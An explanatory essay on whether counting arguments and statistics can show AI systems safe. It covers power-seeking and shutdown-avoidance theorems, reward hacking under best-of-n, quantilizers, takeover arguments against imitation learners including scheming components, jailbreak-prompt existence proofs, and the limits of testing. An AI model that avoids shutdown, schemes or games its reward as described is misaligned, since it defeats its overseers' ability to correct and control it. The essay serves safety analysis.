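Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the best-known mathematical argument of this type in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves among a finite number of states. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the agent always acts to get as much reward as possible. They prove that in many environments most reward functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open and, in particular, to avoid shutdown.

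For example, an agent might be able to enter a shutdown state or one of three other states, and then stay there permanently. It tries to maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them. The shutdown state gets the 4 in six of these, because the other three rewards can then be assigned in 3 × 2 × 1 ways. In the remaining 18, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

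The general proof swaps rewards between states. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with another state's makes it best to avoid shutdown. This pairs every assignment of rewards that favours shutdown with a different one that does not, so at least half of all assignments make it best to avoid shutdown. The example allows three such swaps, so there are three assignments against shutdown for each one in favour.

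Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use the larger number of swaps to strengthen the result. In one of their examples, this raises the guaranteed share from a half to three quarters. In a case like the one above with N alternatives to shutdown, the guaranteed share is N/(N + 1). They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the best choice.

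"Most reward functions" here means most ways of rearranging the rewards, with each rearrangement counted once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If developers deliberately gave shutdown the highest reward in 99 of every 100 systems they built, 18 of the 24 assignments would still favour avoiding shutdown, but only one system in 100 would have such an assignment.

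Turner found in later work that the share also depends on what the goals are about. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button three times. If its first press is red, later presses have no effect and its camera shows only black. If its first press is green, the camera shows a circle after each later red press and a square after each green one. A goal can rank the last picture, the whole series of pictures, or the whole series of pictures and presses. The table counts each possible ranking without ties once.

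| What the goal ranks | Possibilities after losing control | Possibilities after keeping control | Share of goals that favour keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last picture | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| All pictures | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| All pictures and presses | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With goals of the last kind, the tendency to keep control disappears. An agent that has lost control can still press the buttons in four different orders, and any of these may be the best order under the goal. Turner found the same pattern generally in environments without chance events. The tendency is strong for goals about everything the agent observes, weaker for goals about states, and absent for goals about whole histories of observations and actions. Goals about outcomes may well be more realistic, since developers seldom want a machine to press buttons in a certain order for its own sake, but this is a judgement about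 developers and training that does not follow from the theorem.

### From the theorem to real systems

Turner no longer thinks the theorems are much use for judging the risk from AI. By 2024 Turner was calling both papers irrelevant counting arguments and regretting the thousands of hours spent on such theorems. The mathematics still holds, but Turner thinks it does not match how rewards work in training. In modern methods, a reward mainly controls how strongly an experience changes the network's parameters, so the finished network need not have reward as its goal. Turner still worries about people who build autonomous agents and give them large projects.

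Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorem but argues that it does not support fears of a catastrophe. Money helps with many of Thorstad's goals, but this does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank, because other people's welfare matters too. Similarly, an agent may find power useful without wanting it enough to disempower humanity. In the theorem, power means the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek it to help people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it.

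Thorstad also reverses the result by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If 97 of the 100 states are in Dreamland, the highest reward falls there in 97% of assignments. By the theorem, entering Dreamland would then be optimal for most assignments, and developers could make agents harmless by adding enough such states.

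A defender of the theorem could reply that an intelligent agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds this plausible, but accepting it means giving up the idea that every rearrangement of the rewards is equally relevant. Without that idea, the large number of states outside shutdown is no longer a good reason to expect an agent to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. Someone who would help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Under most rearrangements of their values, that person would prefer one of the crimes. This does not mean that they nearly became a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would not make it more likely that they did. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to be able to learn enough about morality to prefer its own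 shutdown to disempowering humanity.

That expectation needs evidence as much as the pessimistic one does. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research and gave sensible moral reasons, which suggests it understood what was wrong with the idea. A schemer with the same understanding would give the same answer, so the conversation is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do.

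### When a count is evidence

A count is evidence about a system to the degree that the counting resembles the process that produced the system. When we know almost nothing about that process, a count can still serve as a starting point. In Carlsmith's example, one person in a town of 1,000 is a murderer. Without further information, one in a thousand seems a reasonable chance that any given resident is the murderer, although one good clue could change that estimate completely. The hazy argument for scheming gives a weaker starting point, because it is much less clear what should count as one "way" of becoming a schemer than what counts as one resident.

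Arguments for safety have to meet the same standard. Nearly every possible setting of a large network's parameters produces gibberish, which is harmless in most uses. But training does not pick settings at random, so the number of harmless settings is almost no evidence of how a trained model will behave.

It would be more informative to train many systems in the same way and count how many turn out to be dangerous. Mingard and colleagues could do something similar for overfitting because their networks were small and they could tell from the test inputs which function each network had learned. Training thousands of large models would be far more expensive. Researchers would also need a way to recognise schemers, since a successful one behaves in training like a system that is not scheming.

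## When search or an adversary chooses the behaviour

A developer may know exactly what share of a finished system's outputs are unsafe and still badly misjudge how often it will fail in use, because a program or a person may select among its outputs or inputs. For example, a program may generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or a person may search for a request that gets past a chatbot's safety training. The unsafe share is still correct under the original probabilities, but selection changes how likely each output is in use. How much the failure rate can rise depends on how far selection can shift the probabilities, and for some kinds of selection we can calculate a limit on that shift.

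### Keeping the best of many samples

In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model generates n answers to the same request, a second program scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The distribution that the candidates come from, before any selection among them, is the *base distribution*. Suppose that a fraction ε of it is unsafe. If the score has nothing to do with safety, the user's chance of getting an unsafe answer is still ε. If every safe answer outscores every unsafe one, the user gets an unsafe answer only when all n candidates are unsafe, which has probability ε^n. But if the unsafe answers score highest, a single one among the candidates is enough, and the chance is

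1 − (1 − ε)^n.

This is also the chance of at least one failure in n separate uses, but here all n samples go into one answer. If ε is one in a million, the best of 100 samples is unsafe in about one in 10,000 answers, and the best of a million samples is unsafe in 63% of answers.

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n answers, but the score only approximates what the developer wants. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that this makes best-of-n vulnerable when the approximation holds only for typical samples. A larger n brings in more unusual answers, and an unusual answer with an inflated score wins. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In a simulation in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the score was wrong only for the answers it ranked highest, and the true quality of the chosen answer eventually fell as n grew. Even when the errors affected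 only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, a more cautious selection rule did 10% better than best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards. This is roughly the expected threshold, since 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one answer from the top 5%.

*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of atypical answers. This works as long as the penalty is small for typical answers and large for answers with inflated scores, so the method needs a reliable way to tell the two apart.

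An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its probability under the base distribution. The chance of choosing an unsafe answer is therefore at most nε, however bad the score is. For 100 samples and an ε of one in a million, this limit is one in 10,000, almost exactly the figure above.

Researchers more often measure selection by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the base distribution. This is the average, over the answers that the selection produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the selection makes each answer. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the known result that the divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For a million samples this bound is only 12.8, yet the best of a million can be unsafe 63% of the time. Because the divergence is an average, it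 can be low even when selection makes a rare disaster much more likely. A selection method with a divergence below 0.1 could still raise the chance of an unsafe answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, since the other 99% of its answers could be distributed almost as before.

### Taylor's quantilizer

If the danger comes from picking the best candidate, one remedy is to pick a merely good one. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea into a design called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the possible actions by score and takes a random action from the top fraction q of the base distribution, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%. When q is 1 it reproduces the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser, which always takes the highest-scoring action.

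MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the work on quantilizers, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. A system trying to cut cancer rates might find that it could do so by giving people another fatal disease first. A maximiser with a carelessly written goal would do this if it scored best. A quantilizer, which uses the weighting, would be unlikely to, because people hardly ever do this.

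The bound takes only a few lines. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Actions in the top fraction q keep their relative probabilities, which now have to add up to one instead of q, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. An action on the borderline gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than that, and all lower-ranked actions get zero. For every action, then,

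Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D)/q.

If each unsafe action counts as a harm of 1, this becomes a bound of ε/q on the probability of failure. With ε at one in a million and q at 0.01, the quantilizer takes an unsafe action at most once in 10,000 choices. It reaches that rate if all the unsafe actions fall in the top 1%. If the best action is one of them, a maximiser would fail every time. But the guarantee weakens as q gets smaller and selection gets stronger. At a q of one in a million, every action the quantilizer takes may be unsafe.

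The bound holds even if nobody specifies the harm. The developer only needs to trust that the base distribution seldom causes it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely safe, even for someone who can't tell which apples are good.

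Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest average score of any method with this guarantee. Such a method cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, because if all the harm came from that action, the method would break the bound. Within that limit, the average score is highest when the best action gets as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is how a quantilizer works. Best-of-100 also makes no action more than 100 times as likely, so its average score cannot beat that of a 0.01-quantilizer.

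### Hidden harms and hidden benefits

The derivation assumes that harm is never negative, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into the score the developer wrote down and a hidden part the developer left out. Suppose the hidden part is never positive, and human demonstrations lose k points to it on average. A quantilizer that starts from these demonstrations then achieves an average true value of at least its average score minus k/q. If k is 1 and q is 0.1, the hidden loss could be as large as 10 points, compared with 1 point for plain imitation. The quantilizer is sure to do better than imitation only if choosing from the top tenth raises the average score by more than 9 points.

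If the hidden part can also be positive without limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee. For example, half of what people do might have a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. These average to zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but the top 1% by score might come entirely from the harmful half. MIRI lists cases like this, where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, as a weakness of the design. Carey shows that only exact imitation keeps a guarantee when hidden effects are unlimited in both directions. When hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or outright maximisation gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

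Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finishing line but was scored on how far right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward. The third was video pinball, where a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a fault. The maximising agents earned high scores on all three tasks but did badly at what the designer wanted. The car parked on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned until it fell over.

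The quantilizers beat the maximisers on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gives a guarantee. This is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee sets a minimum and Carey's networks only approximated a true quantilizer. But the results are weak evidence that selecting from the top is worth the extra risk.

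### Long tasks

Most useful tasks involve many choices, and a quantilizer can make each of them separately. Suppose that in every situation the agent reaches, an action drawn from the base distribution would cause a disaster with probability at most ε. Each step then adds at most ε/q to the agent's risk, and T steps add at most

Tε/q.

If ε is one in a million and q is 0.01, the risk over a 1,000-step task is at most 10%, compared with about 0.1% for someone who follows the base distribution.

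The weak point is "in every situation the agent reaches", because the agent's earlier choices determine which situations those are. Suppose the base distribution describes a careful employee. At each of the first three steps, the top-scoring 1% consists of a single odd shortcut, such as switching off a backup, which the employee takes one time in a hundred. The employee therefore takes all three shortcuts in one task out of a million. After that, an ordinary next action causes a disaster half the time, so the employee's overall risk is one in two million. A 0.01-quantilizer takes all three shortcuts every time. At the next step, the bound on its risk is 1/q times one half, or 50, which no longer rules anything out because a probability can't exceed one.

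A sequence can also be harmful even if each step looks normal. A program that writes a document letter by letter could choose a fairly common letter each time and still produce a text that no person would have written. By the last few letters of a harmful instruction, the base rate of harm is no longer small, because the most likely next letters are the ones that complete the instruction.

Ranking whole plans instead of single steps restores the bound. If the employee's risk over a complete task is one in two million, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of plans for the whole task has a risk of at most one in 20,000. This agent is less useful, because it selects from the top 1% only once. An agent that does so at each of 1,000 steps can make a particular course of action up to 100^1000 times as likely as it is for the employee, which is the source of both its extra performance and its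 extra danger. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, a problem for which Taylor's paper offered no settled solution.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Everything above assumes a benign base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where one would get it, how anyone would estimate its expected harm, and how to choose q. Lowering q seems to improve performance for a while, and then the system may fail without warning. The essay adds that a quantilizer has no reason to build its successors as quantilizers. A related worry is that a system designed to accept good enough results might hand its work to a maximiser. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will seldom do so if the base distribution gives that step a low probability, which makes safety depend even more on the base distribution.

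Some proposals set the distribution by giving each option equal probability. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) first explores until it has seen every state of its environment. It then picks a state at random from those where its sensor shows a high reward, and stays there. This works if good states far outnumber those where the sensor is wrong, as when a household robot gets false readings only in the shower. But the result depends on how the designer divides the environment into states. If the shower were described as a thousand states and the rest of the house as ten, the robot would probably end up in the shower.

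*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a system already known to keep its average risk below some level, such as an earlier version that has been in use for a while. The method caps how much more likely the new system can be than the old one to take any action, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It sets the cap using data from the safe system, which partly answers the question of how to choose q. This looks practical for common and visible harms. But if a harm occurs once in a million actions, a data set of a few thousand will most likely contain no example of it, in which case the data cannot show how high a cap is safe. *Quantilization*, an overview on the AI risk forum LessWrong, describes the original quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

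### Imitating people

If selection causes the problem, a developer could avoid it by training a system only to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that such a system would very likely not cause human extinction, however advanced it became. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that seized control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitation learner probably imitates well, so it probably won't do this.

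This argument infers safety from a proportion, but it includes a premise that such arguments usually lack, which is that the proportion is connected to what the system will do. It weights each behaviour by how likely people are to do it, and training pushes the system towards that same weighting, whereas a count of all possible plans has no such connection.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives mathematical support for part of it. The paper describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the human demonstrator what to do. These requests quickly become rare. For any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time, the paper proves an upper limit on its probability when the imitator is in charge. The result covers the whole course of events, including cases where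 an early mistake changes everything afterwards, so it avoids the problem of the employee's shortcuts. But it applies to an imitator that can always consult the demonstrator, and companies don't train language models that way.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that an imitator could be deadly. Most of these concern some part of the system that pursues a goal of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that very accurate prediction requires choices about what to attend to, and that a part that makes these choices well might find that it could predict even better with the whole world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that nothing this part does has ever had a visible effect outside its own computation. The simplest model that fits its experience therefore covers only that computation, so the part has no reason to try to affect the world outside.

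Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but a system can produce a plan without carrying it out. For example, a simulated manager's plan for building computers is only a set of values in memory unless something sends the emails the plan calls for.

A different worry, from the researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would". A learner that prefers simple rules might therefore adopt the first, and the best possible way might involve taking over the world to be sure of success. Cohen and Hutter respond that no one has ever behaved like that, so the simple rule fits the data badly. A system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from perfect ones. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a text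 predictor that treats its own output as a story about a superintelligent machine and continues it accordingly. The reply is that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so neither their stories nor a good imitation of them would contain a plan that works.

The strangest of the six comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who considers it possible but not likely to be right. A good predictor has to consider many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data to gain influence and will slip in a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter say that such beings would have to choose which world to imitate from some range of worlds, and that it is simpler to suppose that the data come from that range with no beings involved.

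The last argument, adapted from a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that one part of the imitator might be a schemer. To do well in training, the system must then also contain a part that computes what a human would do, and all the schemer does during training is approve that part's answers. Cohen and Hutter remark that a rock could do this equally well. Training should therefore gradually remove the schemer or put its parameters to better use. They consider this reply less than conclusive because it depends on how the network is built, and they trust it less than replies that would apply to any design.

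Together, the replies make a takeover by a pure imitator look unlikely, though they don't show how unlikely. People have only ever acted at human speed and in human numbers, so their record is weaker evidence about a million copies of an imitator working together day and night. The conclusion also applies only to extinction. People commit fraud and start fires, and a faithful imitator would do so at about the human rate.

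The argument also doesn't cover everything developers want to build. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to believe that pure imitation would exceed the abilities of the people imitated. To exceed them, companies add *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system to earn a high score. Cohen and Hutter regard long-term planning agents trained this way as a real threat to human survival.

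A common compromise is to apply reinforcement learning to an imitator while penalising KL divergence from its original behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty becomes unreliable for a sufficiently advanced agent when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, one that weighs many hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence. Such a predictor must give some probability to things the person would never do, because its evidence cannot exclude them all. This does little harm while the system only imitates, but an agent searching for a high score can seek out exactly those actions with only a modest increase in divergence. Cohen and colleagues judged the systems of 2024 too weak to show the full effect, but found signs of it when they trained a language model this way. They suggest replacing "don't do anything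 I wouldn't do" with the stricter "don't do anything I mightn't do".

### Errors close to almost every input

Selection among inputs follows the same arithmetic as selection among outputs. If each request's share of a new user group's traffic is at most k times its share of the old group's, the failure probability rises at most k-fold. This limit doesn't apply to an adversary, whose traffic can consist entirely of a request that the old group never sent.

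When an adversary chooses the input, safety depends on whether the adversary can reach an unsafe one, and a small unsafe fraction may be a poor guide to that. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) give the clearest demonstration in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often called Adversarial Spheres. They wanted to know why image classifiers that are almost always right can be led into error by changes too small for a person to notice. To study this with data they understood completely, they had a network identify which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 in a 500-dimensional space.

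After training on 50 million points, the network classified 20 million new ones without error. Errors were therefore very rare among random points, but a search still found them. On the inner sphere, they were on average only 0.18 from a randomly chosen point, much less than the 1.25 between the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any classifier that makes some errors on the inner sphere, wherever they lie. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, at most one half, and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most a constant times

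Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the upper tail of a bell curve holds a share μ. For a μ of 1% it is about 2.33.

The proof uses the known result that errors are farthest from the other points when they are all gathered into a single cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts 0.98 radii above the plane of the equator, so most of the globe is far from it. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator is one of its 500 coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. Heights follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, so the top 1% begins at 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. The cap therefore starts only a tenth of a radius above the equator. Since nearly all points lie close to the equator, about 98% of the sphere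 is within 0.2 radii of the cap.

Mathematicians call the general phenomenon *concentration of measure*. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region with a substantial share of the probability is close to almost every point.

The distance to the nearest error grows slowly as errors become rarer. If errors fill one ten-millionth of the sphere instead of 1%, the cap starts at 0.23 instead of 0.10, so errors that are 100,000 times rarer are only a little more than twice as far away. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs with varying amounts of data. For the networks whose error rate they could measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest the theorem allows.

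The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors. A simpler network with a design well suited to the task reached such a perfect solution when it had enough training data. With only a million training points, most of the 500 numbers that defined its boundary were wrong, but it made no errors on 20 million test points because the wrong numbers cancelled out for nearly every input. Training rewarded a low average loss, which gave almost no information about the worst case. When the researchers continued training from a perfect solution, the average loss improved, but the worst case became much worse and errors appeared within 1,000 steps.

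### Why geometry does not settle the matter for real data

Theorems that place errors next to almost every input of a very accurate system assume that the data are spread smoothly over the space, as points on a sphere are, so they don't show that every such system has them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested that assumption on photographs. They shrank high-resolution pictures to a series of smaller sizes, so that the content stayed the same and only the number of dimensions changed. They found that pictures of one class fill a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

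This undoes the theorems' guarantees. In one theorem, the guaranteed chance of finding a nearby error depends on a class's highest density. When a class occupies an exponentially small region, that density becomes exponentially high, and the guaranteed chance drops to nothing. Other mathematicians have shown that such tight clustering is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist.

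Even so, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that errors become easier to find at higher resolution for many kinds of network, including some designed to resist such changes. Forcing the classifier into one particular wrong answer took only slightly larger changes than causing any error at all, and the difference shrank as the resolution rose. So real images do show the pattern that the sphere theorem predicts, but the theorem's reasoning cannot fully explain it. The researchers leave open how much of the pattern comes from the geometry, the data and the design of the networks. The spheres are an even looser guide to language models, because there is no agreed measure of distance between two requests.

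### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result about text that needs no notion of distance. They start from the fact that any probability distribution over texts can be written as a mixture of two others:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here P is the model's distribution before it receives any prompt. It mixes a badly behaved component, P₋, with a well-behaved one, P₊, and α is the weight of the bad component. Safety training makes α small. A scoring function rates each sentence on some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good.

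The theorem assumes that the weight α is greater than zero, that text from the bad component has an average score no higher than some negative number γ, and that the two components remain distinguishable. The last assumption means that however long a text from the bad component already is, its next sentence still gives, on average, more than a fixed amount β of evidence that the text came from that component. Under these assumptions, there is always a prompt that brings the average score of the model's reply as close to γ as one likes, or below it. A prompt changes the components' weights the way evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses, so a tiny initial α does not protect the model if the evidence can keep accumulating.

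The prompt length the proof requires grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds a fixed amount to that length instead of multiplying it by a thousand. This resembles the sphere result, where a huge reduction in the error rate increased the distance only slightly.

Wolf and colleagues summarise the theorem as covering any behaviour that a model has a finite probability of showing, which is broader than its assumptions justify. The theorem assumes that the model contains a component that keeps behaving badly and stays recognisable for as long as the text continues. A model that picks its words at random gives nearly every text some tiny probability, but a few scattered bad sentences do not amount to such a component. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model contains one. Wolf and colleagues measured plausible values of β in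 Meta's Llama models, which supports the assumption for the behaviours they tested. Real models also limit the length of prompts, and if α is small enough, the required prompt could exceed that limit. The theorem shows only that such a prompt exists, and does not estimate how often users will send one by accident.

Someone looking for a rare behaviour can still find it. Wolf and colleagues show that a fixed set of instructions placed before the conversation gives only limited protection, under the further assumption that no sentence is overwhelmingly stronger evidence than the rest. Sampling several answers and keeping the best behaved does not guarantee safety either. This method works very well with ordinary requests, because a bad answer gets through only if every sample is bad. But if a prompt makes 99% of the answers bad, 100 samples will all be bad about 37% of the time, and even a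 perfect judge then has no safe answer to choose.

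## How much failure-free testing a claim needs

If a test samples its inputs at random from the same distribution as real use, a run without failures puts an upper limit on the failure probability. A few hundred tests give a useful limit for common failures, but the rarest and worst failures require far more tests than anyone can run.

### The rule of three

Independent tests follow the same formula as independent uses, so a system that fails each test with probability p passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of passing 299 in a row is just under 5%. A tester who sees 299 passes can therefore rule out a failure probability of 1% or more, using a method that goes wrong at most one time in twenty. In general, the 95% upper confidence bound after n tests without failure is the value of p that solves

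(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses both numbers to work out how much failure-free experience engineers need for the safety levels in an international standard.

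| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The last row matters in aviation, where the limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. If each test is an hour of operation, 3 billion tests take about 340,000 years.

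The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If developers ran 299 tests on each of a hundred systems that fail exactly 1% of the time, about five would pass every test, and the bound would be wrong for those five. The chance that a particular system is within the limit also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

To show with 95% confidence that a system will fail at most once on average in N uses, a developer needs about 3N tests without a failure. To show with the same confidence that the chance of even one failure in those N uses is below 1%, the developer needs about 300N. For a service that answers a million queries a day for ten years, that is about 1.1 trillion tests.

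### When some tests fail

Demanding a perfect run is hard on good systems. A system with a failure probability of 0.1%, ten times better than a limit of 1%, still fails at least one of 299 tests about a quarter of the time. The exact interval of the statisticians Clopper and Pearson covers such cases. If k of n tests fail, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is 5%:

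Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the one for a perfect run. To rule out a failure probability of 1%, a tester who sees one failure needs 473 tests in total, and one who sees two failures needs 628. The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the bound looks good enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

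The same method also gives a lower bound if the tester allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early chatbot. Four of 328 harmful requests drew a reply worse than a standard refusal. The observed rate is 1.2%, and the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

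In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could establish the low failure rates that critical software needs. They considered a flight system that is allowed to fail in one of every billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers would have to wait more than a million years on average to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. The equipment was so expensive that they could rarely test more than ten copies.

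Fast testing helps when a system receives inputs slowly in use. If a system gets one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so they gain nothing. Popular chatbots are closer to flight controls because, although a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so many people use them that the number of queries grows just as fast.

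Butler and Finelli then considered two ways to get more out of limited testing. One is a *reliability growth model*. Programmers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and test again, and the model extrapolates from the improvement so far. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies that each further fix cuts the rate about fourfold, so the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes. But programmers can fix a bug only after it causes a failure, and the 23rd bug would do so only once in about 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take some 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug alone would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continues that far.

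The other way is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of the program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, and testers need to measure only the moderate failure rates of the individual versions. If the failures are not independent, the calculation gives no useful limit, and by Butler and Finelli's rough estimate, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%.

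Testing cannot show that the versions fail independently either. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Experiments with less reliable programs give reason to doubt independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. The same problem arises when one AI model checks another. If each misses one dangerous request in a thousand, the pair lets through one in a million only if they don't tend to miss the same requests.

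Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a parallel case in the same year, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone should believe after a clean run. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, then after t hours without failure the chance of getting through another u hours is

t/(t + u).

Judged only by its record, a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year, and 99% confidence in the next year would require 99 years without failure. Anyone who believes after a few thousand hours of testing that a program's failure rate is one in a billion must be relying almost entirely on other evidence, such as reasons to think that the program has no faults at all.

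### What aviation regulators do instead

When equipment wears out or breaks at random, engineers can calculate the very low failure rate of a system with backups from the moderate failure rates of its parts. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume independence for parts with separate housings and power supplies. The assumption doesn't hold for copies of the same software, because every copy contains the same design errors from the start.

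For design errors, regulators replace the number with requirements for the software development process. EASA, the European aviation regulator, explained in reply to objections from Airbus that it translates "extremely improbable" for these errors into a level of confidence in that process. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts the industry standard DO-178 as one way for manufacturers to comply. The current US guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also has a section on development assurance, and manufacturers may propose other methods.

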